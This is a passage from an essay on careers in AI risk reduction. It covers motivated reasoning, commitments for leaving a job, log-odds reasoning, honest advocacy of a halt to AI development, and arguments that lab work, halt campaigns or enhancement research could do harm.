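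Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein reviewed a series of bargaining experiments in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). Participants read the same file from a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist claimed $100,000 from a driver. The experimenters assigned each person to the plaintiff's or the defendant's side and offered a bonus for correctly guessing what a judge would award. In one early experiment, the plaintiffs' guesses averaged about $14,500 higher than the defendants'. Pairs whose guesses were further apart were less likely to settle.

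The variation most useful to Ruth changed only when people learned which side they were on. When they learned it before reading the file, the average gap between their guesses was about $18,500, and 28% of pairs failed to settle. When they learned it after reading, the gap was about $7,000, and only 6% failed to settle. The bias seems to arise mostly when people read the evidence already knowing which conclusion suits them. A person who studies a strategy's prospects after accepting a job in it is in the same position as the people who learned their side first, and so is more prone to this bias.

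Much older research studies people who argue against their own opinion. In the best-known experiment, by Festinger and Carlsmith, participants did a long, boring task and then told another student that it was enjoyable. Participants paid $1 for this later rated the task as more enjoyable than those paid $20, according to the summary in *When numbers fail*. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to say something untrue, while people paid $1 reduced their discomfort by coming to believe what they had said.

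If that explanation were right and applied to careers, a campaigner on a small salary would be more likely than a well-paid lab researcher to persuade herself to believe in her cause. But the theory behind it has had problems. *Dissonance reduction as emotion regulation* describes the standard modern version of the experiment, in which students write a forceful essay against their own view. The theory predicts that students who feel free to refuse will change their attitude more than those who feel they have little choice.

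Vaidis and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They found no significant difference between the students who felt free to refuse and those who did not. But both groups ended up closer to the position they had defended than students who wrote a neutral essay. So the evidence that discomfort causes this shift is weak, but the finding that people move towards what they have argued held up in this study.

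Jobs that involve arguing for a conclusion may therefore be the most likely to change what their holders believe. Someone on Ruth's team who runs tests all week has less reason to worry about this than the colleague who writes up why a model is safe to release.

### Advocates and enhancement researchers

By that standard, halt advocates are more exposed than most lab staff. They make the same case to officials and journalists every week, much as the debaters do, and an advocate who sounded unsure whether a halt was achievable would probably persuade fewer people. Advocacy groups also have to tell donors that more money would make a difference. ControlAI's guesses about its chance of winning a ban came from such an appeal.

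An advocate is more comfortable believing that alignment is hopeless at the present pace, that governments can be persuaded, and that people at the companies are reckless or deceiving themselves. These beliefs are roughly the reverse of those that suit a lab researcher. An advocate can easily accept Bengio's and Zarkesh's letters and dismiss Hubinger's belief that his company is trying its best. Benton now has a similar stake in the idea that outside evaluation can make companies safer. He may have held it before he left, but his new colleagues are unlikely to talk him out of it.

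Enhancement researchers have a motive to believe that AI will arrive late or that a halt will succeed, since otherwise their work won't be ready in time. A lab researcher can see a monitor fail within days, and an advocate learns within a year or two that a bill has died. Someone who hopes to raise the ability of people not yet born could work for 20 years without getting any evidence about whether the plan will help with alignment. Failed experiments would correct her beliefs about genetics, but not her beliefs about AI. She also has only a few dozen colleagues, and nearly all of them chose the field because they thought it mattered.

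A resignation from Anthropic is news around the world, while few reporters would write about a campaigner who quietly lost faith in a halt, so the public record may exaggerate how far drift is a problem of labs in particular. Lab staff do have far more money at stake. But a lab can employ people who disagree with its strategy, as Anthropic evidently does, while a campaign for a halt could hardly keep staff who publicly called a halt a mistake.

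### What Ruth could do before she starts

The bargaining experiments support writing down one's estimates before taking a job, and preferably before applying. Ruth would record her 10% for alignment, her 15% for an attainable halt, her all-things-considered figures and her reasons. Carlsmith did something similar in public, and said he felt lucky to have set out his core views before joining a company.

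Ruth's old estimate is only a starting point, because she should expect to learn something. She could also write down which results would change her mind, and by how much. For example, she might decide that a successful test of a monitoring method is one and a half times as likely if alignment is solvable as if it isn't. One such success should raise her estimate that alignment is solvable from 10% to about 14%. To justify an estimate of 30%, her total evidence would need to be nearly four times as likely if alignment is solvable. If she finds that she is at 30% and can't name the evidence beyond that one test, she should suspect that the job has changed her belief.

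Knowing about the danger is much less useful. When experimenters told bargainers about the bias beforehand, the gap between the two sides' guesses did not shrink. The bargainers expected their opponents to be biased but not themselves. When experimenters instead asked each side to list the weaknesses in its own case, the share of pairs who failed to settle fell from 35% to 4%. Ruth could do the same once a year, writing the best case that her project won't help or that her company is worse than its rivals. This takes an afternoon, though a lawsuit file is much simpler than the prospects of alignment, and she will have no judge's award to check her conclusions against.

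Carlsmith and Zarkesh both recommend keeping in touch with people outside the company. This probably helps stop a whole office from forgetting that other views exist. But the debaters kept most of their new beliefs after hearing an hour of opposing arguments, so an occasional conversation with an advocate may not be enough. Zarkesh's views shifted only after three months of such conversations. By then Zarkesh no longer had the job, so it is hard to tell whether the conversations or the end of the job caused the shift.

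Money is simpler to deal with in principle. Carlsmith took equity in Anthropic, acknowledged the conflict of interest, and planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value. In the discussion of his post, an Anthropic employee who had legally pledged half of their shares to charity said that the shares barely affected their judgement, and that friends, status and the pleasure of having inside knowledge affected it more. Another reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. A pledge also leaves some conflict of interest, because the charities receive more if the company does well. Refusing equity would remove the interest in the share price, but not the attachment to colleagues.

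Ruth can set conditions for leaving in advance, which are meant to work even if her beliefs drift. She might decide to resign if the company releases a model against the written advice of its safety team, or if two years pass without her team's findings changing any decision. She could recognise either event without first deciding how dangerous AI is. A condition such as "if the company becomes reckless" would be nearly useless, because her idea of recklessness might have changed by then.

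Good conditions for stopping or leaving are hard to write. Asked in an interview when he would halt development if he ran an AI company, Karnofsky said he couldn't name a level of capability in advance. It would depend on the state of alignment and on what a pause could achieve politically. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether people who stay to sound the alarm will get the chance. It predicts that companies will reserve key information for senior staff and restrict it further as the stakes rise. A junior researcher who has resolved to leave at the decisive moment may never learn that it has come.

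People can also rewrite their conditions. Zarkesh notes that Anthropic removed a commitment to pause unilaterally in certain circumstances, and attributes this to competitive pressure. Ruth would be under less scrutiny than a company, and could change a private list without telling anyone. She could make this harder by giving a copy to a friend who works on another strategy and agreeing that the friend will ask about every item on a set date each year. Having to explain why a condition no longer counts should be enough to make her notice that she has changed it, even if the friend has no power to make her resign.

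The community could protect its own estimates in a similar way, by collecting independent impressions from applicants before they know whether they have the job. It could then give those early estimates some weight when deciding where it needs people, instead of relying entirely on what staff believe after five years. Repeating the survey would also let it measure drift. If 100 successful applicants and 100 who narrowly missed out gave new estimates a year later, and individual changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, a difference of about eight points between the groups would probably be detectable. Part of that difference might come from rejected applicants deciding that the job was never worth having, and part from what the successful ones had learned on the job. Interviews about their reasons could help separate the two causes, and the same survey would work for campaigns and genetics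 projects if enough people applied.

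## Working on a plan that one expects to fail

Even after considering her colleagues' opinions, Ruth gives alignment only a 30% chance, and she thinks a halt is unlikely to work too. Whichever job she takes, she will probably spend years on a plan that fails. Many people in a good portfolio are in the same position. When the 100 people in the earlier example pooled their views and accounted for crowding, 36 of them became advocates, although all 100 thought a halt would probably fail.

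People who expect their plan to fail may be tempted to act as if it will succeed. They may reason that if it can't succeed, everyone is doomed anyway, so assuming that it can does no harm.

### Convenient assumptions

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that humanity was almost certain to fail at alignment, and that people working on the problem should aim for "death with dignity". He meant that they should keep trying their best without deceiving themselves about the odds. One of his examples was research on the internal workings of AI models, which he expected would at best let somebody warn a company's managers that a system might be planning to deceive them. The managers would carry on anyway, because the warning was uncertain and competitors were close behind. He still thought it better for people to have tried to produce the warning.

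Yudkowsky rejects acting as if an unlikely scheme will work. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will be because something turned out easier than anyone expected and people who had kept track of their real situation were ready to use the opportunity. Someone who has spent years planning for an imaginary situation may be unable to use it.

He also thinks that people never stop at one convenient assumption. Suppose a campaigner assumes that the United States and China will sign a treaty, because otherwise her campaign is pointless. Later she assumes for the same reason that inspectors will be able to find secret training runs, and then that the treaty will last for decades. If the assumptions are independent and each has a 20% chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. She may not have noticed that her plan now depends on something so unlikely,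 because each assumption seemed no worse than the one before.

Suppose her treaty plan is worth 100 units if all three assumptions hold and nothing otherwise, while a plan to improve inspection methods is worth 2 units in any case. The treaty plan has an expected value of 0.8 units, so inspection is the better choice. But if she takes the assumptions for granted, she compares 100 with 2 and chooses the treaty plan.

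The assumptions behind a real plan are often linked, which makes the plan more likely to succeed than if they were independent. Countries worried enough to sign a treaty might also accept inspections and keep to the deal. If the second and third assumptions each had an 80% chance once the earlier ones had come true, the overall chance would be 12.8%.

Yudkowsky's other reason is that plans in an unfamiliar field do worse than expected. He says that a plan that appears to have a 40% chance of working has no chance in practice. That is too strong to use as a rule, since it would exclude nearly every AI safety project, and he gives no record of past plans to support the figure. But it seems sensible to lower an estimate when a plan has many untested parts.

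None of this counts against Omar choosing advocacy when he thinks there is a 5% chance that a halt is attainable, because the expected-value formula already includes that 5%. He would make the mistake Yudkowsky warns against if he then treated the halt as certain in his next decision, for instance by refusing to learn anything that would be useful if no halt happened.

Events since 2022 support Yudkowsky's point about unexpected opportunities, but they also count against part of what he wrote that year. He argued that the problem wasn't mainly political, because if the more careful companies stopped, another would destroy the world perhaps a year later. By 2025 he and Soares were calling for an international halt, and in 2026 the heads of several leading companies backed a slowdown. Anyone who had committed entirely to a doubtful technical scheme in 2022 because politics seemed hopeless would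 have been badly placed to help.

### Counting progress in log odds

A person who thinks humanity's chance of survival is close to zero may see little point in doubling it. Yudkowsky's answer was to measure progress by the log odds of survival. If *p* is the probability of survival, the odds are *p* divided by (1 − *p*), and

Log odds = log₂ (p ÷ (1 − p))

The unit is the bit, and each doubling of the odds adds one. The table shows three improvements of about one bit.

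| Chance of survival before | After | Gain in percentage points | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 95% | 5 | 1.1 |

If a person knows the present chance of survival and what each job would do to it, log odds and expected value lead to the same choice. By either measure, a job that raises the chance from 1% to 2% is better than one that raises it to 1.5%. The choices can differ when the person doesn't know how bad the situation is.

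Suppose a mathematician thinks that alignment is either very hard, with a 1% chance of survival, or moderately hard, with a 50% chance. One job would raise the 1% to 2% and do nothing in the moderate case. Another would raise the 50% to 60% and do nothing in the very hard case. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, the first job adds half a percentage point on average and the second adds five. Measured in log-odds, however, the first adds 0.51 bits on average and the second only 0.29. She would choose different jobs under the two measures whenever her credence in the very hard case is between about 37% and 91%.

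She should take the second job if she wants people to survive. Choosing by log odds would lower the chance of survival by 4.5 percentage points, and a gain in log odds, measured in bits, helps nobody if the world is lost anyway.

Maximising average log odds also penalises gambles. Suppose one plan would give humanity a 0.5% chance for certain, while another would give it either 0.1% or 1%, with equal probability. The gamble gives 0.55% on average, so it is the better plan. But its average log odds correspond to a chance of only about 0.32%, so someone who maximised them would choose the first plan. A reader of Yudkowsky's proposal pointed out that such a person might even avoid finding out how a gamble had turned out, because learning the result lowers log odds on average.

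Defenders of the measure compare it with a gambler's savings. A gambler with a 51% chance of doubling their money and a 49% chance of losing it all should refuse the bet if they expect many more chances to play, because later winnings build on whatever they still have. Work on AI safety may build up in the same way. If ten projects each double the odds of survival, together they raise the chance from 0.1% to 51%. The first adds only 0.1 percentage points and the last adds 17, but the last project's gain depends on the other nine, so counting in bits gives all ten equal credit.

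Log odds are useful for judging projects that build on one another, but misleading for choosing between different views of how hard the problem is. The mathematician could choose her job by expected value, then count bits to stay motivated once she has started. Yudkowsky expected a handful of projects to add a few bits and bad news to take away more.

### Playing to outs

Many people found Yudkowsky's slogan discouraging. Jeffrey Ladish (2022), in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, took it seriously even though it was published on April Fools' Day, because Yudkowsky had been saying similar things since late 2021. Ladish agreed with the strategy but disliked the name, which made him think of terminally ill patients who have stopped fighting.

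He preferred an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering, "playing to your outs". A player who is far behind will usually lose if they try to limit the damage. A good player instead works out which cards could still win the game, called "outs", and plays so that drawing one would be enough, knowing that it probably won't come.

The effects of the two slogans seem to depend on the person. Ladish knew a leading alignment researcher who lost motivation after constantly hearing from Yudkowsky that every plan would fail. But one of Yudkowsky's readers said the bleak message had finally convinced them to work on alignment. Another person needed a period of mourning and acceptance in 2017, but didn't want to feel that way hour by hour while working. These anecdotes suggest that people can work without expecting to win, but they don't show whether such people do better or worse work than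 those who expect to win.

Ladish knew that his advice could encourage convenient assumptions, which he distinguished from steps that have to go right in any successful plan. Such a plan will probably need several unlikely things to happen, and he thinks it is reasonable to work on one of them even if the others may never happen. An enhancement researcher whose work depends on a long halt could be doing this. She can work on one necessary step and leave the halt to its advocates without assuming that it will happen. But she would be assuming it if she stopped following news about the halt because her work made no sense without one.

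Ladish's readers had other worries. Nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, whereas a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck. Someone who believes that only a drastic plan is left could therefore ruin better chances without noticing them. Readers also worried that the slogan could be taken to mean that winning justifies any sacrifice. Improving humanity's chances by two percentage points might justify a great deal of hardship, but improving them by 0.02 points might not.

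Another reader expected that 100 people each playing to their own outs, without shared leadership, would often work at cross-purposes. The portfolio approach should help with this. Ladish accepted that rash plans were a risk but thought too few people were trying to make good plans.

About a year later, an alignment researcher used Ladish's phrase for people who act as if alignment is easy because they think everyone is doomed otherwise. Ladish had tried to prevent this misreading. The researcher disagreed with such people and kept working on "hard" alignment, the problem of controlling strongly goal-directed AI that would by default destroy everything people value. The researcher thought this work had the higher expected value, because the hard case was likely enough and their own plan for it workable enough.

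Several people replied that alignment really did look easier than before, partly because language models seemed to learn a lot about human values from their training data. If that evidence made the easy case likely enough to reverse the comparison, the researcher should switch. It would be wishful thinking, though, to switch because the hard case was too unpleasant to think about, when the researcher's probabilities hadn't changed.

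### Commitment without belief

Scientists often develop theories that they doubt. The philosopher Larry Laudan used the term "context of pursuit" for the stage of research when people work on a promising but unconfirmed theory. In *Rational Endorsement*, Will Fleisher (2018) calls the attitude that suits this stage "endorsement".

His example is Ellie, an imaginary entomologist who studies the brightly coloured Madagascan sunset moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is poisonous. Ellie thinks they are probably right, but hardly anyone is testing a newer theory that the moths use the colours to signal to each other. She takes up the signalling theory, plans her experiments around it and defends it in print, though outside work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

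Fleisher thinks Ellie is being perfectly rational. A person shouldn't believe something they think is probably false, but they may endorse it unless they know it is false. They can also keep endorsing it despite results that would make a believer give up, which is useful because early evidence against a theory is sometimes misleading. If few people are working on a theory, that is a good reason to pursue it but no reason to believe it. Ruth would need a very similar attitude under the portfolio approach if she moved into enhancement research to fill a gap.

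In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher says that endorsement shouldn't guide people when they bet, build things or advise on public policy, where they should go by their actual credences. A lab role includes some tasks that suit endorsement and others that call for credences. Ruth, for example, could spend a year assuming that she can get a new monitoring method to work, because otherwise she might abandon it after the first bad result. But when she writes the risk assessment for a new model, she should say how likely she really thinks the monitor is to catch dangerous behaviour.

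Zach Barnett (2019), in *Philosophy Without Belief*, reaches a similar conclusion by starting from people's independent impressions. In one of his examples, five people vote on the answer to a logic problem. One is right 90% of the time and each of the others 75%. If everyone copies the best player, the team is right 90% of the time, but if they all vote for their own answers, it is right about 93% of the time. A weaker player can therefore have good reason to vote for an answer she thinks is probably wrong.

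Barnett also imagines a doctor, Holly, who agrees with four colleagues that drug Y works better than drug X, while 45 other doctors favour X. In past disputes, the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should therefore give her patients X, because they need the treatment most likely to work now. She may still do her research on Y, since the profession benefits if somebody checks the less popular drug.

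Holly can argue for Y sincerely because it seems better to her when she looks at the data herself. Ruth might lack this advantage if she moves into enhancement only because it is short of people, since it may never have seemed the best plan to her. Barnett thinks that people hold assigned views less sincerely, and that many philosophers are more creative when they defend a view that seems right to them. Ellie manages without this advantage, but she is a fictional example. A community that needs people for a neglected plan should probably look first for those who already find it promising.

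Endorsement may also be hard to keep separate from belief, since even debaters who argued a side chosen by lot drifted towards it.

Some philosophers object to separating endorsement from belief. Elizabeth Jackson calls it spineless to assert a theory in a talk and then admit over drinks to being only 40% confident in it. Fleisher replies that it takes courage to keep defending an unpopular view and humility to admit that it may be wrong, and that endorsement lets people do both. In *Against Publishing Without Belief* (2024), Rima Basu compares academics with journalists, who are also under pressure to publish, and connects the practice with the spread of misinformation. According to *Is Scientific Theory Commitment Doxastic or Practical* (2003), Richard Jeffrey thought that scientists should give society probabilities without favouring any theory.

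### Telling the public about low odds

Fleisher's defence against the charge of insincerity depends on the audience. When a philosopher defends a controversial theory at a conference, the listeners expect to argue about it and aren't supposed to believe it just because the speaker said so. But when a speaker reports experimental results, the audience has to trust the speaker.

A minister who meets someone advocating a halt is more like someone reading an experimental report, because the minister can't check most of what the advocate says and assumes it is her honest opinion. If she says that inspectors could detect any secret training run, while privately thinking they would probably miss some, she is misleading the minister. She can't excuse this by saying that she endorses the claim without believing it.

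But an advocate who expects to lose doesn't have to hide it. She needs to persuade people that AI is dangerous and that a halt would be better than the present race. She doesn't need to claim that governments will probably agree to one. Omar could firmly believe that AI is dangerous and a halt would be better, while thinking there is only a 5% chance that a halt is attainable. Ruth could tell a journalist that she thinks a halt is unlikely but still the best chance available.

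Someone who doubts that a halt would do any good is in a different position, because to campaign for one they would have to misrepresent the main thing they were asking for. A community can reasonably ask people to work on a plan they expect to fail, but it shouldn't ask them to campaign for one they think is a mistake.

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that plain speaking also works better. He describes a dinner where he had encouraged the other guests to tell an elected official what they really thought. The strongest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

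Soares's other evidence is the response to his book with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. He admits that most elected officials declined to comment, and that the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public. He was also promoting the book at the time. The responses suggest that some influential people will listen to a blunt warning, but they don't show that those people would support a halt.

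Soares uses "courage" to mean naming what one thinks is the real problem, and he says this is compatible with being polite. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence fails his test if they talk only about terrorists making biological weapons. A lab employee passes if they say that nobody should be racing to build superintelligence, that all the companies should ideally shut down, and that they are building it anyway because they expect to do it better than their rivals. By this standard, Ruth could take the lab role and still say publicly that she expects her project to fail.

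Honesty may be politically damaging. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. One of its drafters thought a slightly weaker bill might have become law. Soares had advised the drafters to be far more explicit about extinction. He thinks politicians saw the bill as ordinary regulation of a new industry, and that annual reports seemed an odd request from people who feared that everyone would die. He and the drafter each took the veto as support for their own view, so it can't settle the argument.

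A critic in the discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* thought a stronger bill would have been easier to attack and less likely to pass. Soares recalled saying much the same at the time, but believing the bill would improve the public debate even if it failed. He added that hindsight might have affected his memory.

Other readers objected to Soares's advice on how to talk about the danger. He recommends presenting it as an obvious and serious threat. One reader replied that treating a disputed claim as obvious annoys listeners, who may wonder whether the speaker thinks they are stupid. It is better to state the concern plainly while making clear that it may be new to listeners. Soares agreed that people should consider what their listeners already believe, and said he didn't want anyone to pretend to find something obvious.

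Someone who puts the risk at about 25% may also be unable to follow his advice to say simply that the race should stop. One participant argued that, on this view, a badly designed stop could make many possible futures much worse. The participant compared such a call to the Iranian leftists' demand for an end to the Shah's regime, when much depended on how it ended. Someone with this view can still be frank by saying which kind of stop they would support or, if they don't support any, that the danger is real and society should do more about it.

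A PauseAI worker had hoped that people who joined over more familiar concerns would later come to share the group's main worry, extinction. But when PauseAI's material went to a Facebook group of about 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI, nobody took it up, and campaigns about copyright attracted little attention. The worker now wants PauseAI to lead with extinction in everything it does. A few failed campaigns are weak evidence, but they suggest that avoiding the subject of extinction doesn't reliably bring in more supporters.

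Supporters may lose heart if they hear how poor the odds are. A newcomer told Soares that dire warnings leave ordinary people feeling powerless, and that campaigns should publicise their victories as well. A campaign's chances may also depend on whether people think it can win, so a discouraging forecast could make failure more likely. An advocate can be honest about the poor odds and still show that joining could improve them by giving two estimates. She might put the chance of a halt at 2% if the campaign stays at its present size and 10% if it grows tenfold.

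Exaggerating the odds would also distort the portfolio. Suppose halt advocacy deserves a weight of 20 and all other work a weight of 80. If returns to additional people are logarithmic, 20% of people should be advocates. If the advocates claim three times their real chance of success and everyone believes them, advocacy's weight rises to 60 and its share of people to 43%. The false number would have drawn the extra people away from work where they would have done more good.

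Yudkowsky considered the argument that working on a plan one expects to fail could still help, because false hope might raise money and keep people calm until a real opportunity appeared. He replied that people would then need to trust one another and act together quickly, and that those who had heard the false estimates would have no reason to believe the next one.

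## When one person's contribution is another person's harm

If Ruth's project at the lab fails, she may assume she has lost only her time. Some halt advocates would say she also helped an AI company move faster. Some lab staff, in turn, believe the advocates' campaigns could put the world in more danger.

The portfolio approach assumes that every strategy does at least some good. If a strategy does harm overall, each person who joins it makes things worse, so the best number of people to have in it is zero, however neglected it looks.

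### The case against lab jobs

The Effective Altruism Forum author who doubted whether insiders would get to sound the alarm also bluntly opposes taking lab jobs. When software engineers ask whether to work at a frontier lab, the author always says no, arguing that a lab's main product is research that brings superhuman AI closer and that no lab is on track to control such a system.

In the author's view, working only on safety doesn't solve the problem, because companies use safety research to build and sell better models. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers widely regard it as an alignment technique, but it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Developers can also use tests for dangerous abilities as targets for improvement, and studies of a model's internal workings could suggest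 more efficient designs. Carlsmith's job at Anthropic is to help design the character of its model Claude, which might make the model both safer and more popular.

The author also rejects the usual reasons for joining. A researcher who makes a useful discovery may be under contract to keep it secret. Someone who hopes to steer the company must first gain influence there without adopting its outlook, then push against its commercial interests and survive the backlash. An engineer good enough to be hired can probably already do good research elsewhere, and so would gain little from the experience. The argument that a less careful person would otherwise take the job works only if the applicant's own safety work would really help and policy work is hopeless, and the author thinks policy is far from hopeless.

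One reader asked how a lab could align its systems if nobody there knew how. The author replied that if outsiders found a reliable method, the lab's other engineers could apply it, and that building stronger models before anyone has such a method is suicidal.

Another reader accused the author of being fatalistic only about labs. The reader argued that if a lab has even a 20% chance of building an aligned superintelligence, a person who raised that to 20.01% would have achieved something incredible. A critic answered that the harm might outweigh this gain. Suppose non-profit researchers would have an 80% chance of solving alignment given enough time. The critic calculated that a lab researcher who reduced this chance by 0.0025 percentage points, by speeding up AI, would cancel out the 0.01-point gain.

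The critic's figure is correct if success by either group is enough and the two succeed independently. In four-fifths of the cases where the extra 0.01 points would help the lab succeed, the non-profits would have succeeded anyway, so the overall chance of success rises by only 0.002 points. A loss of 0.0025 points by the non-profits matters only in the 80% of cases where the lab fails, so it lowers the overall chance by the same amount.

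But this assumes that the non-profits still get their chance after a lab fails, and by then a failed superintelligence might already have killed everyone. Suppose instead that whoever finishes first decides the outcome, and labs have a 90% chance of finishing first. The researcher's 0.01 points are then worth 0.009 points. The researcher would cancel out this gain by raising the labs' chance of finishing first from 90% to 90.015%.

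Ruth can't measure changes this small, but she can convert them into time. If each extra year before superintelligence cut the risk by two percentage points, a gain of 0.01 points would be worth just under two extra days. If 5,000 researchers shared the credit equally for three years of AI progress, each would have brought superintelligence forward by about five hours. On these made-up numbers, Ruth would do more good than harm even if she sped up the company as much as a typical researcher does. If she reduced the risk by only 0.001 points, the gain would be worth about four and a half hours, and she would do slightly more harm than good.

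Some safety work speeds up AI progress more than other safety work, though. A researcher who invents a method as useful as human feedback could bring superintelligence forward by months, while one who protects a model from theft may not speed it up at all. So the answer depends more on what Ruth would do at a lab than on whether she works at one.

The reader and the critic eventually traced their disagreement to whether the labs were seriously trying to solve alignment. The reader expected successful alignment research to look like ordinary machine learning, so the labs' efforts seemed serious. The critic thought the labs were only pretending and would sideline anyone whose warnings threatened their profits. If alignment requires experiments on the strongest models, the non-profits' 80% is far too high, because the non-profits don't have those models.

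### 80,000 Hours' advice on lab jobs

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) answers "it's complicated". It says some roles at these companies are probably among the best jobs anywhere for reducing the danger from AI, and others may be extremely harmful. Promising roles include safety research, information security, and writing the rules a company follows before it releases a model. It advises people to avoid most other roles, including sales, fundraising and work on more powerful models, unless they are very confident that the company is a force for good.

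Whether the company acts responsibly matters more for some jobs than for others. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is useful even at an irresponsible company, but that working on its public relations is not. It also warns that companies have suggested other roles to people who applied for safety jobs, so an applicant could end up doing work they meant to avoid.

80,000 Hours thinks "someone else would do it anyway" is a weak excuse for doing harmful work. A company offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if the work is harmful, that person will probably do more harm than the runner-up would.

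Its advice on speeding up AI is less strict than the forum post's. It considers it reasonable to refuse work that mainly accelerates progress towards transformative AI, but allows exceptions where the reduction in risk is larger. It also suggests that people should stay away unless they are financially and psychologically ready to quit and less sensitive than average to social pressure.

80,000 Hours last substantially changed this advice in August 2024, and that version was still online in September 2026. It treats work done after a model's initial training as less likely to accelerate AI, which is now badly outdated because developers have since made much of their progress at that later stage. The advice also predates the agent escapes of 2026 and Bengio's appeal to lab employees to leave.

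A newer page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, says lab employees have rare influence that may soon disappear. It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained commitments from it. Jade Leung, who led its governance work, became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo left to found the AI Futures Project. Two of the three examples involve people who used their experience elsewhere, which gives some support to taking a lab job for a few years but little to staying.

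80,000 Hours may not be a neutral adviser. It discloses that Karnofsky, who co-founded its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, complains more broadly that the movement 80,000 Hours belongs to has grown too close to AI companies. Still, the advice from 80,000 Hours does not read like a recruiter's. 80,000 Hours calls the argument about acceleration "very powerful" and tells readers to distrust what a company's staff say about the company's good effects.

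### How a campaign for a halt could do harm

Critics of halt advocacy worry that warnings about AI will persuade some governments not to build it but convince others that it is powerful enough to build first. This objection was stronger a few years ago, when few ministers thought about AI. By the autumn of 2026 the United States and China were already holding talks on AI, so campaigners could tell them little new about its power. Campaigners might still give the idea of racing to a country that had not considered it.

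Kokotajlo's worry that companies would resume the race with far more computing power applies to a halt that ends on schedule as well as to one that collapses. 80,000 Hours calls this a hardware overhang. Suppose the computing power available to developers doubles every year, and governments ban larger training runs for four years without limiting chips or data centres. When the ban ends, developers could use 16 times as much computing power at once. Researchers would have no time to study the systems in between, which might have been weak enough to be safe but similar enough to the dangerous ones to be worth studying. A halt that also covered chips and data centres would mostly avoid this problem.

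A halt that binds only the careful companies can do a different kind of harm, by leaving careless ones to build superintelligence first. Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of being first and would cause a catastrophe 20% of the time if it were. A careless company has a 40% chance of being first and would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time. The overall risk is 28%. If campaigners persuade only the careful company to stop, the risk rises to 40%. If each year of delay lowers the risk by two percentage points, the careful company's departure would have to delay the careless one by six years to offset the increase.

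People who want companies to stop unilaterally can reply that the careful company isn't much safer than its rival. If either would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time, the careful company's departure doesn't raise the risk, and even a short delay is a gain. The dispute is therefore partly about how much safer one company is than another.

Clumsy campaigning is another risk. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety advocacy* encourages people with political or communication skills to consider careers in advocacy, but warns that poor advocacy can damage its own cause. In the United States, opinion on AI doesn't yet divide clearly along party lines. A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so a campaign that won over one party while repelling the other could make a treaty almost impossible. Even if a halt is an excellent idea, adding a campaigner who alienates legislators is worse than leaving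 the job unfilled.

### How enhancement could do harm

Some of the most specific arguments against research on human intelligence amplification (HIA) come from Benson-Tilsen, who promotes it. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), he says he will probably continue because he expects it to reduce the danger from AI, but he asks for counterarguments. He gives many himself in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. He doesn't believe all of them, though he admits some give him real pause.

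His main worry is that enhancement would speed up some kinds of work more than others. Very intelligent people help most where progress depends on difficult ideas, as it does in both alignment and exploratory AI research. People can do exploratory research with ordinary computers, and governments would struggle to detect it. Regulation depends more on persuading the public and lawmakers, so greater intelligence might speed it up less. AI researchers could then get ahead of the people trying to control them.

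Suppose ordinary researchers would need 30 more years to solve alignment and 40 to invent a cheap way of building superintelligence, so alignment would come first by ten years. If enhanced people made alignment research 1.5 times as fast and AI research twice as fast, both would take 20 years and alignment would no longer come first. If they doubled the speed of both, alignment would still come first, but by only five years. If alignment would have come second anyway, speeding up both by the same factor would never put it first.

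Enhancement could even undermine the halt it depends on. A treaty might limit the computing power used to train a model. If better methods halve the power needed each year, developers will need about a thousandth as much after ten years, or about a millionth if enhanced researchers double the pace of improvement. Training that once needed a giant data centre might then run on a few computers in an office, which inspectors may not be able to find.

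Supporters can't avoid these problems by enhancing only people who would work on alignment. Benson-Tilsen thinks such a restriction would be mostly impractical and morally fraught, so he assumes the technology would be open to everyone. He also notes that money and status already attract clever people to AI companies despite the warnings, and might attract enhanced people too.

One of his readers pointed out that almost none of the millions of people with an IQ above 145 work on the danger from AI, and concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little for strategic judgement. Estimates in the discussion of how many people have an IQ that high ranged from about one million to 11 million. Another reader argued that raising intelligence without wisdom is dangerous when the main threat comes from capable people developing technology unwisely.

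Benson-Tilsen tentatively suggests that good strategic judgement needs both high intelligence and other, rarer traits. More intelligence would still help people who have those traits. Nobody has tested this, and people who lack the traits might cause the harm. A person choosing enhancement research should therefore consider who would use the technology as well as how to make it work.

### The unilateralist's curse

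In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a danger that arises when any one member of a group can act for everyone. In their example, which 80,000 Hours quotes, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too risky, because somebody could use it to make a weapon. One disagrees and mentions it at a conference, and the details soon become widely known.

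When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them determines whether the act happens. This is called the unilateralist's curse. If an act is harmful and each of ten people independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it good, the chance that nobody makes the mistake is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. The chance that at least one person acts is therefore about 65%, even though each of them is right 90% of the time.

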